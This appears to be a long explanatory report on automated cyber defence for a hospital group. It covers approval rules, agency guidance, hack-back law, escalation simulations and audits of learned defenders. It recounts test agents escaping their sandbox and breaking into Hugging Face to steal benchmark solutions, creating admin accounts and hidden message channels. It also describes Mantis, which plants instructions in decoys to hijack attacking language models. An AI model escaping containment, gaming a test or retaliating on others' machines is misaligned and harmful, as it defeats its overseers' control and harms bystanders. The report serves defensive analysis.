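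These rates come from 12 people who had five minutes per alarm and saw no recommendation, so the hospital would have to measure its own. The formula also requires a numerical value for every outcome. A hospital may reasonably insist that a person approve any action that could kill a patient, even though the delay could also be fatal.

People can be accountable for automated actions without approving each one. A manager who approves a rule for isolating laptops can answer for the isolations that follow from it. Sasha Slankamenac, quoted by IT-Online, would rather have people set the policy and thresholds, and approve only the consequential decisions. Otherwise, he warns, an organisation can automate its whole investigation and still have to wait for one person to approve the response.

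An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine similarly calls for systems that decide and act in real time while people set intent and policy and oversee the results. It argues that lack of authority to act is a bigger problem for many organisations than lack of data, and says that participants in simulated attacks often hesitate under pressure.

The staffing arithmetic supports this position, since 10 hours of approvals a day is manageable and 101 hours probably isn't. But a bad rule can repeat one person's mistake hundreds of times, so the hospital still needs its caps on isolations. Slankamenac doesn't expect teams to shrink, because experienced people still have to set the limits, check the agent's work and handle the cases it escalates.

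A more sceptical view is that human approval becomes a formality when software works at machine speed. An NCSC blog post reprinted in New Business lists among the risks of AI agents that they can act faster than people can meaningfully review. An analyst who had to approve all 1,010 alerts in one eight-hour shift would have about 28 seconds for each. The analysts in the Moosmann study had five minutes and still failed to give the right answer one time in six. A reviewer who approves everything has an r of zero, so asking for approval has no benefit, and the delay lets the intruder do more damage.

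This objection is weaker when reviewers get 40 requests a day and have 15 minutes for each. During an outbreak, the defender can also ask one question about the shared cause instead of a separate question about each of 64 laptops.

To test whether the hospital's approvals have become a formality, the SOC could plant one wrong proposal a day that the software won't carry out, whatever the reviewer answers. After 20 days, a reviewer with an r of 85% would have refused about 17 of them, compared with none for a reviewer who approves everything. Counting refusals of real requests isn't enough, because if 99% of the defender's proposals are right, the 40 daily requests will include a wrong one only about once every two or three days.

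### What the cyber agencies advise

The Five Eyes cyber agencies published joint guidance on AI agents on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC et al., 2026), they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to increase the agents' independence gradually.

The agencies say that the people who design or run a system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An agent should have a person's approval before any high-impact action, such as deleting logs. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious employee asks an agent to install a security update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

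Taken literally, the advice would keep AI agents out of much of a defender's work, because tasks such as isolating a hospital server are not low-risk. The guidance also mainly concerns agents built on language models, so it does not cover most playbooks and trained detectors, even though wrongly isolating a server does the same harm whichever program does it.

The agencies also recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default, which is harder to apply to defence. Stopping is sensible for an agent that pays invoices, because a late payment usually does little harm. But if a defensive agent stops while an intruder is encrypting files, the damage continues until someone answers.

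The NCSC's blog post on the joint guidance emphasises responsibility more. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, organisations should decide in advance who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. The reprint in New Business adds that these people must have the power and the incentive to intervene.

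Incentives influence what reviewers approve. One engineer told Alahmadi and colleagues that most analysts who monitor other companies' networks are afraid not to report an alarm to the customer. Similarly, if the hospital blames its analysts for every missed intrusion but never for a needless isolation, they will probably approve almost everything.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC published interim advice on agents on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took actions nobody had authorised. The NCSC plans to replace it with formal guidance. Turner says the advice is to match human involvement to the possible consequences. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends human oversight, technical limits, real-time monitoring and named people or groups responsible for what the agent does.

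The NCSC also suggests organisations may want to run experiments in office hours first, and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. But a 40-hour week covers only 24% of the time, and an intruder can choose to attack during the rest. The hospital could leave its existing playbooks running at night while it tests an agent in the daytime.

### A procedure for the hospital

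The hospital group could write down a rule for each kind of action before it turns the defender on. The table gives an illustration.

| Action | Who decides | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Delete copies of a phishing email | Software | No answer needed |
| Isolate a laptop, within the cap | Software, while the duty analyst watches | The isolation expires after a set time |
| Isolate a server | Duty analyst, then a named deputy | The server owner's written default applies |
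| Cut off a site | The site's duty director, then a named deputy | The site stays connected, with narrower blocks |

The defender should block a server's internet connections before asking the analyst whether to isolate it, which limits the damage during the wait. If the intruder then does a tenth of the remaining £600,000 of damage in that time, asking is worthwhile up to a probability of about 71%, compared with 60% without the block.

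If the duty analyst answers nine requests in ten within five minutes, four of the 40 daily requests will go unanswered. An equally reliable deputy would reduce this to about two every five days, unless the same problem keeps both from answering. An intruder may have disabled the hospital's email and phones, so requests need to reach people by a route that doesn't depend on the hospital's network.

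The server's owner should choose the default for the remaining cases in advance. The security system could isolate a backup server automatically, since a few hours without backups usually does little harm. It could leave a patient-records server connected inside the hospital but block its internet access. An intruder might deliberately trigger these defaults by flooding the approvers with requests, so the owner should choose one the hospital can tolerate.

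The request should show the approver what the machine does, who owns it, the original records behind the suspicion, the most plausible harmless explanation, and the consequences of wrongly approving or refusing. Analysts in the Moosmann study often complained of missing information that was in the logs or the inventory but that they hadn't found in time.

It should also list recent and planned changes to the network. One SOC that Alahmadi and colleagues visited investigated a large amount of unusual traffic and found that it came from a new security tool nobody had told the analysts about.

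The approver should then write a sentence naming the evidence behind the decision. Repeating the alert's title shouldn't count. For a sample of requests, the software could hide its recommendation until the approver has made an initial judgement. This would show how often the recommendation changes people's minds, and whether their decisions improve as a result.

Any duty analyst should be able to halt the defender without asking permission. The NCSC says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug", which Turner reports may mean cutting an agent's network access and its connection to the underlying AI model, as well as stopping the program. The hospital should also cancel the defender's permissions and any pending actions.

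Halting the defender doesn't reconnect the machines it has already isolated. The analyst needs a list of every action still in force and a way to reverse each one while the defender is off. The defender shouldn't be able to alter that list, for the same reason ASD's ACSC and its partners advise against letting agents write to their own logs. Once a person has reversed an action, the defender should need new evidence to repeat it.

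An intruder who has stolen an analyst's account could use the same control to turn off the hospital's defences. Halting the defender should therefore take effect immediately but alert a second person, and restarting it should require two people. While the defender is off, the hospital would have to rely on its playbooks and staff, so it should practise working this way, including at night.

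## Responses that reach outside the defended network

So far the hospital group's defender has acted only on machines and accounts that the group controls. But an intruder sends commands from a machine the group doesn't control, and the group may be tempted to let the defender act against that machine too.

The defender can often respond to an outside machine without touching it. Blocking the machine's address at the hospital's border changes only what the hospital's equipment accepts, even if the machine is in another country. The hospital can also ask the company that hosts the machine to shut it down, which leaves the decision to a company that knows who its customer is. Entering the machine, deleting its files or flooding it with traffic is a counter-attack, or "hacking back".

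Lawfare, a legal publication, makes a similar distinction. Companies lawfully monitor their own networks and block malicious traffic there, while offensive operations typically involve acting on someone else's network. CSET and the Alan Turing Institute excluded action beyond the defended network from their idea of autonomous defence. They also wanted defenders to keep logs that would help people judge whether each action was lawful and proportionate.

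### Why the attacking machine often belongs to someone else

Intruders often work through computers that they have hijacked or rented, so a server that attacks a hospital may belong to a university that doesn't know it is involved. Internet addresses also don't reliably identify who is using them. A mobile network can put hundreds of customers behind one public address, and a cloud company may give an address to a new customer minutes after the last one leaves. Sometimes a contractor with permission to test one company's defences mistypes an address and attacks another company by mistake.

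Attackers can also plant evidence against someone else. The malicious software that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained clues pointing to North Korean hackers. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky showed that a key clue was forged, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* argues that attackers using AI agents can also spread a campaign across several AI providers, so that no single provider, victim or agency can reliably reconstruct it.

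The hospital therefore has to estimate both whether the traffic came from a particular server and whether the server's owner is to blame. Suppose it is 95% sure of the server, but only one such server in ten belongs to the attacker. Disabling the correct server saves the hospital £10,000 more than blocking its address would, since the intruder can soon switch to another server. Disabling an innocent owner's server costs the owner £100,000. On average, disabling the server gains the hospital £9,500 and costs innocent people about £90,500.

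### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its network. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to find and exploit software weaknesses, and had tried to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions.

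According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model that sorts the company's alerts helped connect several signals that together exposed the intrusion. Staff closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement. Analysis agents then went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, but Hugging Face still didn't know which model was behind the attack. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, suspected a leading AI laboratory because the attack was so sophisticated, according to Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap*.

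OpenAI's technical report describes how OpenAI and Hugging Face linked a breach at Hugging Face to an OpenAI test run. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in its research systems led OpenAI to investigate the test run, but it had not yet seen any link to Hugging Face. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in a third party's account. OpenAI passed these on, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same account and the name of OpenAI's package server.

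OpenAI stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, and disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages. By 25 July it had halted all training and use of the main model involved. But the last recorded action in the Hugging Face intrusion was on 13 July, a week before anyone knew whose agents they were. Hugging Face had contained the attack without identifying the attacker.

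A counter-attack based on the traces in that investigation could have hit the following targets.

| Trace | Whose it was | What a counter-attack would have hit |
|---|---|---|
| Rented container that ran the agents' commands | A customer of the cloud company Modal | The customer's own work, and logs of the attack |
| Account that held credentials and attack files | A user of another online service | An outsider whose password had leaked |
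| Text-sharing and screenshot websites | Public services | Strangers who used the same services |
| Package server | OpenAI | Research systems at a company unaware of its role |

Attacking the package server might have worked, because the agents were using it to reach the internet. Telling OpenAI would have had the same effect with less risk, if Hugging Face had known the server's role. The container is a clearer case. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, said that a customer had left it open for anyone on the internet to run code, and that Modal's own platform was not compromised (quoted in Willison, 2026).

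Destroying the container would also have destroyed evidence. Bruce Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's later technical timeline, which says that staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from the container during a "counter-intervention". They used these logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions. The timeline's summary doesn't say who gave permission. This was ordinary cooperation if Modal or its customer handed over the logs, but if Hugging Face took them itself, it acted on someone else's machine, even if it had good reasons.

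### How automatic retaliation could escalate

Schneier asks readers to imagine that the model had been Chinese and had come from a Chinese company. He thinks the result would have been an international crisis. Automatic retaliation could make such a crisis worse even if nobody wanted one:

1. A criminal hijacks a university server in country B and uses it to attack a hospital in country A.
2. Country A's defender blames the server's owner and disables the server.
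3. Country B's defender detects a foreign attack on a university, traces it correctly to country A, and disables the machines it came from.
4. Country A's defender now has good evidence of an attack from country B. It treats this as confirmation of its first judgement and widens its response.
5. Officials in both countries start looking for someone to call.

The original mistake becomes harder to see at the fourth step because the evidence of hostility is now real. A defender that focuses on one suspected intruder may find more signs of intrusion because it looks harder, but retaliation can provoke real hostility from someone who was not an enemy before.

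If each reply takes two minutes and has a 90% chance of provoking another, the exchange averages ten strikes and lasts about 20 minutes. An exchange of that length would end before officials who need an hour to reach each other could intervene. It could also spread to more organisations. If every strike hits two organisations and each replies 90% of the time, the number of strikes grows on average by 80% a round, reaching about 357 in the tenth round of replies.

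### What games and simulations have found

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020), a report from the American research institute RAND, describes a wargame in which people played governments in an East Asian crisis and the armed forces had autonomous weapons. The speed of these weapons led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. Wong and colleagues also warned that machines might miss the signals people use to show restraint. This was a single exploratory game about military forces rather than network defenders, so it shows how such escalation could happen but not how often.

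In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) used language models instead of people. Eight copies of one model each ran a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Each day they could send messages and choose from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack. One of the three starting scenarios was a cyber attack. All five models tested showed some escalation, often in patterns that were hard to predict, and models launched nuclear weapons in rare cases.

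Those models are now old, and each game used a single model for every country. Later studies partly support the finding. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis. The two groups broadly agreed but differed significantly on particular actions. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three newer models played 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and one model that was restrained in open-ended games became much more aggressive when it had a deadline.

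Elbaum and Panter (2025) offer the most useful criticism in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. They reran the Rivera experiment with two simple changes that users could make themselves, and escalation fell substantially. This suggests that the models' aggression depends a lot on how people set them up, which is reassuring only if the people who deploy a defender take care. None of these simulations tested network defense software, which has a much narrower range of actions than a head of state.

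### Why cyber operations have seldom led to war

Political scientists who study real cyber operations are generally less alarmed. Valeriano and Maness (2014) found that only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states engaged in cyber conflict between 2001 and 2011, mostly at a low level. Lonergan and Lonergan (2023), in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, argue that cyber operations are poor tools for escalation because they take a long time to prepare and have limited, uncertain effects. Governments can also keep quiet about them, which makes it easier not to respond. Israel did bomb a building in Gaza in 2019 that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already fighting.

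Some of these reasons would still hold for automated systems. Disabling a server does the same damage whether a person or a program orders it, so a long exchange between defenders is more likely to leave many computers disabled than to start a war. People could still die if hospitals depend on some of those computers.

Other reasons for restraint would not apply to automated defenders. They need little preparation for each strike, and the record of restraint comes from operations on which people had time to reflect. Automation could also make rare accidents common. If one operation in 10,000 caused a serious crisis, 100 human-approved operations a year would cause about one crisis a century, while 100,000 automated counter-strikes a year would cause about ten a year.

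### The law in late 2026

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bars people from entering computers without authorisation, and it has no exception for victims who pursue an intruder. Tom Graves, then a congressman, proposed bills in 2017 and 2019 to give such victims a legal defence, but neither reached a floor vote, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 12 August, set up a narrower programme in which vetted companies could spy on foreign criminal groups or disrupt their systems under government contract. MTPR's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (2026) reports that the government would choose the targets, and that each company would set aside $1 million for the government to collect if the company didn't meet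 its obligations. The Record reports that officials must approve every operation in writing beforehand and may not approve one that would cause loss of life or amount to a use of force. SiliconANGLE adds that a company must stop at once if it exceeds its approved limits or hits an American system by mistake.

The memorandum doesn't change the anti-hacking law or give a hospital the right to strike back at an intruder. Even approved companies may face lawsuits, because anyone who suffers a loss from a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act can sue. The law firm Cooley considers it unclear whether such a suit would survive against a participating company (*New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to 'Hack Back'*, 2026). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy asks how companies would be protected if an approved operation damaged a third party's systems. It also notes that the operations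 will almost inevitably involve foreign people or machines, so companies would have to deal with foreign law as well.

The law firm Barnes & Thornburg said detailed eligibility rules were due in mid-October. On 21 October, *Immunity May Not Protect Gov't-Backed Cyber Operators* (Weinstein, Podair and Saini, 2026) still described a programme that officials had been instructed to build. A separate bill would let the president license "cyber privateers" to seize foreign criminals' assets and keep a share. KSL's *Mike Lee runs bill allowing American hackers to target foreign cyberthreats* reports that the bill went to a Senate committee, so it does not yet authorise anyone to act.

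US authorities already have their own powers to act. The FBI's September 2026 strategy includes tools for remote surveillance and disruption with a court's permission, according to Mondaq's *Declassified*. Companies can also file civil lawsuits, which Microsoft has used to take down botnets, or networks of hijacked computers. Operations with court backing can still do harm. Microsoft's 2013 action against the Citadel botnet drew criticism for the damage it did to innocent third parties, according to IR Global's *Is The Cyber Posse A Good Idea?* (2026).

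In the United Kingdom, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation or to impair its operation. Wanting to stop an attack is not a general defence for the victim. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 separately allows police and intelligence agencies to interfere with equipment under a warrant, which normally needs the approval of a current or former senior judge. For operations abroad, intelligence agencies can also rely on a minister's authorisation under the Intelligence Services Act 1994. The hospital group can therefore report an intruder to the authorities, but it has no right to use its defender to enter the intruder's machine.

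Japan gives the state a more explicit power to disable attacking machines. Laws passed in May 2025 allow the police and the armed forces to enter and neutralise servers used in serious cyber attacks, including servers abroad. The government set 1 October 2026 as the start date. An independent commission must normally approve each operation in advance, but officials can notify it afterwards when there is no time to get approval. Only designated police officers can carry out the police operations. Private companies have no such power, and Japan's law against unauthorised access still applies to them.

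### Traps for an intruding agent

Inside its own network, the hospital is free to deceive an intruder with fake administrator accounts, fake passwords and empty servers. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use these, so an alert from one is much more likely to be real than an ordinary alert. If a fake account attracts one intruder and one careless employee a year, half its alerts are real, compared with 1% for the hospital's main detector. After the Hugging Face attack, SANS recommended such traps because AI agents lose time on decoys, which they cannot easily tell from real credentials and systems.

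Defenders can also use text to trap an intruding language model, because the model reads the files it finds. Some of those files could send it through an endless series of worthless folders. The hospital's own agents might read the same files, so its software needs a list, hidden from intruders, of which files are traps.

In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) tested Mantis, a system that hides instructions in decoy services for an attacking language model to read. Some instructions keep the model busy, while others are meant to make it open a connection through which the defender can control the attacker's machine. Mantis succeeded more than 95% of the time in their tests.

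Defenders can keep the model busy with false information without leaving their own network, but taking control of the attacker's machine means running a command on a computer they have no permission to use, even if the command travels out through the intruder's own software. In the Hugging Face case, such a command could have run inside a Modal customer's container and given Hugging Face control of a bystander's system, while the real agents remained at OpenAI.

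Files that report their location after a thief opens them, called "beacons", are in a grey area, according to John Carlin, a lawyer at Paul Weiss quoted in Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits*. He says a beacon that causes damage looks more like traditional hacking back. The hospital would be wise to get legal advice before using any beacon, since even a harmless one runs on someone else's machine.

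### Limits on outside action

Technical limits are the safest. The hospital can route all of its defender's outgoing traffic through a gateway that allows only a short list of destinations, such as its software supplier. It can also withhold the tools and credentials the defender would need to attack another machine, which is more reliable than a written instruction not to retaliate.

A list of permitted destinations isn't enough by itself. OpenAI's agents escaped through the package server, one of the few systems they were allowed to reach. OpenAI concludes in its report that defences should have several overlapping, independent controls. At the hospital, one control could restrict the defender's connections, while a separate system that the defender cannot alter could detect and block unexpected outgoing traffic.

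The defender should have no authority to retaliate, however confident it is. It can still prepare a request to a hosting company or the police. A named official would approve the request after a waiting period of perhaps an hour, while staff check who owns the attacking machine and whether someone has scheduled a test. The request should give the exact time of the attack, since the address may since have been reassigned. It should also ask the host to preserve the machine's logs before shutting it down. The host should judge the request itself, because if it automatically obeyed every complaint, attackers could use forged complaints to knock innocent customers offline.

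The hospital can usually wait because it can block the address immediately. Suppose an attack does £1,000 of damage a minute and a block stops 95% of it. Waiting an hour then costs the hospital £3,000, far less than the average harm of £90,500 to innocent owners in the earlier example. If blocking doesn't work, the hospital can disconnect its own affected machines, within the caps it has set for doing so.

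Attackers leave little time during an incident to decide who can act or to establish outside contacts. MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign* reports that Brett Leatherman of the FBI warned that some automated intrusions have gone from targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In the campaign, which began on 30 November 2026, the FBI tells organisations to decide beforehand who can act in an emergency and to require human approval for important AI decisions. It also encourages them to establish relationships with the FBI before they need help.

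Operators also need contacts with one another. OpenAI and Hugging Face were already in touch on 17 July, but they found the connection only when they compared credentials three days later. Security teams could exchange such details sooner if each had a night contact and they agreed on a way to compare stolen credentials, server names and attack times without revealing customers' data. AI laboratories could also keep a private register of their tests, so that a victim could ask whether one had escaped.

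Governments have begun to set up something similar. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Either government could use it to ask the other whether an attack came from its agencies, a criminal or a laboratory's runaway test. Without the channel, suspicion could grow quickly. China revised its law on mobilising civilians for defence 16 days after the American memorandum on private hacking, according to Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability*, although the timing doesn't show that one caused the other.

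A communication channel between officials helps only if the automated defenders wait long enough for people to use it. In the exchange with a reply every two minutes, officials who needed an hour to reach each other would first speak about 40 minutes after the last strike. If both countries' defenders had to wait two hours before acting abroad, those officials could talk before the first strike.

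## Training and testing a defender before giving it authority

A hospital can read a playbook before turning it on, but it has to test a response policy that a neural network has learned by trial and error. Each agent in KEEP, one of the two defenders described below, chooses its actions using about 476,000 learned numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether the agent will disconnect an operating theatre.

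Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production that learned its response policy through reinforcement learning, so the case for such defenders depends on measurements from simulators.

### Learning to defend a simulated network

Researchers most often compare learned defenders on CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) Challenge 4, the simulated network on which Singh and colleagues trained their team of five agents. It was built for a contest that closed in May 2024. Each of the seven defended segments has one to six servers and three to ten user machines, and the simulator draws new numbers for every run so that an agent can't memorise the layout. A further segment belongs to a contractor. No agent defends it, and the attacker always keeps a foothold there.

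A run lasts 500 steps. Some of the alerts that an agent sees are false alarms that ordinary users set off. The simulator reports each alert once, so an agent that needs it later has to store it. The agent can then:

- analyse a machine or set up a decoy, which takes two steps
- remove malicious programs from a machine, which takes three steps and fails if the intruder has full control
- restore a machine, which takes five steps and always removes the intruder but interrupts the machine's services
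- block or allow traffic between segments

The team loses one to three points when a simulated user can't reach a service, and up to ten when the attacker disrupts the critical industrial service. A perfect score would be close to zero, and a team that does nothing scores about -6,593.

The standard attacker chooses its moves from a table of probabilities. After taking full control of a machine, for example, it uses half its moves to look for other machines and divides the rest equally between attacking the industrial service and degrading ordinary ones. It doesn't adapt its plan to the defenders' behavior.

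Training repeats these runs thousands of times. Suppose an agent's critic, which estimates future reward, predicts that the team will lose 20 more points. The agent restores a server and the team loses only 12. Training then makes the agent slightly more likely to restore a server after similar alerts. If the team loses 30 points instead, training makes that choice less likely.

Training usually gives less weight to later losses. Singh and colleagues reduced the weight of a loss by 1% for each step of delay, so a loss 100 steps away counted for about 37% of its value. This helps the program learn, but it also reduces the penalty for failing to stop an intruder who waits.

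### How KEEP and H-MARL Expert choose a machine

*Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) describes KEEP, which represents the network as a graph whose points are machines, files, open ports and segments, joined by links. A neural network averages the features of each point's neighbours and transforms the result. It does this twice, so its description of a machine reflects everything within two links. KEEP adds a summary of all the machines the agent can act on, so that the agent can weigh a problem on one machine against problems elsewhere.

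The same scoring function then rates every possible action on every machine. KEEP turns the ratings into probabilities:

probability of an action = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all actions

If restoring a server scores 2, restoring a laptop scores 1 and analysing the laptop scores 0, KEEP chooses among them at random with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, respectively. If the hospital adds a machine, KEEP can rate it with the same function, without retraining.

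H-MARL Expert is a version of Singh and colleagues' method in which a hand-written rule, rather than a learned policy, picks the kind of action. If an agent has any strong sign of an intruder, such as a malicious file or a connection to a decoy, the rule selects a learned recovery policy, which picks a machine and whether to remove the malicious programs or restore the machine. Otherwise, the rule selects a learned investigation policy, which picks what to analyse or where to put a decoy. The program stores each alert until an agent has dealt with it.

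When Singh and colleagues had the program learn the top-level choice too, instead of using the hand-written rule, its score fell sharply, from -129.53 to -181.62. King and colleagues report that KEEP finished fifth in the contest and was the best entry without hand-written rules, so the four ahead of it presumably used them. But when Singh and colleagues added a third policy that could block traffic, their hand-written rule for choosing among all three made training unstable, while the learned choice worked well.

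### The November 2026 audit

Rice and colleagues chose KEEP and H-MARL Expert for their audit because researchers use both as reference points. The developers of both released their trained programs, but those for the four contest entries ranked above KEEP were not released. The audit closely reproduced both published scores, then examined what contributes to them.

| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
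| Published score | -193.68 | -129.53 |
| Reproduced score | -191.34 | -131.34 |
| Score in the audit's main set of 100 runs | -187.32 | -136.43 |
| Points charged per run for restores | 77.46 | 37.20 |
| Restore charge as a share of the loss | 41.4% | 27.3% |
| Score if agents don't wait until they are free | -286.90 | -282.41 |
| Score against a damage-focused attacker | -1,115.65 | -842.76 |

The simulator deducts one point for every order to restore a machine, but the contest's published reward tables don't list this penalty. Some penalty is reasonable, because wiping a machine inconveniences its users. But if an agent gives the order while still busy with an earlier action, the simulator discards the order without reporting an error and still deducts the point.

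KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid this by checking whether an agent is free, so almost all of KEEP's penalties are for restores that happened. When Rice and colleagues turned off the check in H-MARL Expert, the simulator carried out exactly the same actions in all 100 runs, but the loss more than doubled. A defender without the check could therefore score much worse than H-MARL Expert while protecting the network equally well.

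In the main set of runs, about 40 of the 51 points in H-MARL Expert's lead over the other defender also come from lower total penalties for restores.

KEEP's random choices have a large effect on its results. Rice and colleagues replayed the same 100 starting situations with different random draws by the policy. The scores for one situation typically varied by 59.39 points (the standard deviation), while the differences between situations had a standard deviation of only 21.03. The share of the variance due to KEEP's own draws is

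59.39² / (59.39² + 21.03²) = 88.9%

An average over 100 runs therefore has a standard error of about 6.3 points, but the top two contest entries were only 4.65 points apart. If those entries varied as much as KEEP, distinguishing them reliably would take about 1,400 runs of each.

KEEP did much worse, scoring -552.22, when it always took the action with the highest probability. An operator might want to run it that way to remove the randomness.

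The score is also a poor measure of wrongful actions. Only 45.6% of KEEP's restores were on a machine that had an intruder just before the restore finished, so about 42 of its 77 restores in each run wiped a clean machine. The figure rises to 71.6% if a restore counts as correct whenever the machine had appeared in an earlier alert. Singh and colleagues compared two other defenders that both scored about -180, but one wasted 28.0 recoveries for every 10.5 useful ones and the other wasted 3.7 for every 5.8.

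Retraining adds more uncertainty. After repairing faults in KEEP's training program, Rice and colleagues trained it from scratch three times, changing only the random starting point between runs. The three versions scored -189.97, -218.71 and -316.72. The released version's good result is therefore weak evidence of how well the next version a supplier trains will perform.

These problems extend beyond one benchmark. *SoK* (2026), a survey of 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning for cyber security, identified 11 recurring pitfalls in how researchers model, train, evaluate and deploy such systems. Every paper had at least two, and the average was 5.8 per paper.

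A hospital considering a learned defender should ask its supplier which version produced the score, which attacker it faced, and how much the results varied. It should also ask what the supplier counts as a correct action, and whether it counted every action the defender ordered or only those that took effect.

### A supervisor that already knows the answer

Rice and colleagues originally built their test equipment to measure what a human supervisor adds, but in the audit they replaced the human with a script. The script can see exactly which machines the intruder controls. It orders the agent responsible for one of those machines to restore it, then waits at least 32 steps before giving that agent another order.

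When the script sent its orders immediately, only 60.5% took effect with KEEP and 35.8% with H-MARL Expert, mostly because the agents were busy. When it waited until an agent was free, about 99% took effect. The table shows how many points the script added to each defender's score.

| Attacker and delivery of orders | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attacker, sent immediately | -12.8 | -24.3 |
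| Standard attacker, held until the agent is free | +12.5 | +3.3 |
| Damage-focused attacker, sent immediately | +452.3 | +98.5 |
| Damage-focused attacker, held until the agent is free | +624.9 | +414.8 |

The two smallest gains and KEEP's small loss are hard to distinguish from chance. But with H-MARL Expert, sending orders immediately made a supervisor with perfect information do more harm than good against the standard attacker. The restores that took effect helped, but the penalties, including those for discarded orders, outweighed the benefit.

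If an analyst at the hospital overrides the agent by clicking "restore" and the software silently drops the order, the analyst will believe that someone is dealing with the machine. The software should keep the order until the agent is free, or report at once that the order has failed.

The experiment shows much less about human judgement. The script never has to find the intruder, never gets tired and never mistakes a clean machine for a compromised one. It also only adds restores, so it can't show how well a person would reject a wrong restore, or whether automation bias would lead them to approve it. The large gains against the damage-focused attacker suggest that supervision helps most when the defender is doing badly, though a real supervisor would first have to notice that it was.

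### What the reward teaches a defender to protect

Choosing a reward means deciding how many lost machines are as bad as one unnecessary restore. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) tested whether simpler rewards would avoid setting this ratio badly. One reward gave a point for each step on which no machine was compromised. Another did the same but took away a point if every machine was compromised. They compared these with the usual detailed rewards, which subtract points for each compromised machine and sometimes for each disruptive action.

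In one study, researchers trained 25 defenders with each reward and tested each defender 1,000 times. They also changed the measure of compromised machines to the highest number at any point in a step, because an ordinary score may not show a machine that an attacker takes over and the defender cleans within the same step.

In simple networks of 50 machines, defenders with the two simple rewards averaged 9.8 and 6.6 compromised machines, while those with the most detailed reward averaged 16.1. Another simple reward, which only subtracted a point when the whole network had fallen, did worst at 26.8. Under that reward, a defender that avoids total defeat gets no further guidance.

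Bates and colleagues recommend simple positive rewards as the default, but their results on a version of CAGE Challenge 2 are less clear. Switching from the standard reward to the simple one lowered the average number of compromised machines only from 1.41 to 1.29, and in the worst 5% of cases it raised the number from 2.02 to 3.11. With the simple reward, the attacker also disrupted the most important server 0.28 times per run, compared with 0.03 under the standard reward, although it gained full control of machines in that part of the network far less often. A hospital whose main concern is one patient-records server might reasonably prefer the standard reward.

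In some tests, the order of moves mattered even more than the choice of reward. In the 50-machine networks, defenders trained with the one-point reward kept the average number of compromised machines to 0.9 when the attacker always moved first. Real intruders don't take turns, and when the order was random, so that the attacker sometimes moved twice in a row, the average rose to 27.

### Unfamiliar networks and attackers

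Many earlier defenders read the network as a fixed list, which ties them to one layout. When King and colleagues renumbered every machine in CAGE Challenge 2, the performance of their graph-based design that still depended on machine order fell to about the level of random actions. The performance of the designs that rated each machine with the same function changed by less than 2%.

King and colleagues also trained defenders on one random network of 40 machines and tested them on 50 new networks of the same size. The best graph-based design scored 0.996 out of 1, compared with about 0.2 for the older designs. Its score dropped on networks with more than 50 machines. The largest network they tested had 100 machines, while the hospital group has 10,000, and they acknowledge that larger networks may need further work on speed. Someone would also have to translate the simulator's simple actions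 into changes to real equipment.

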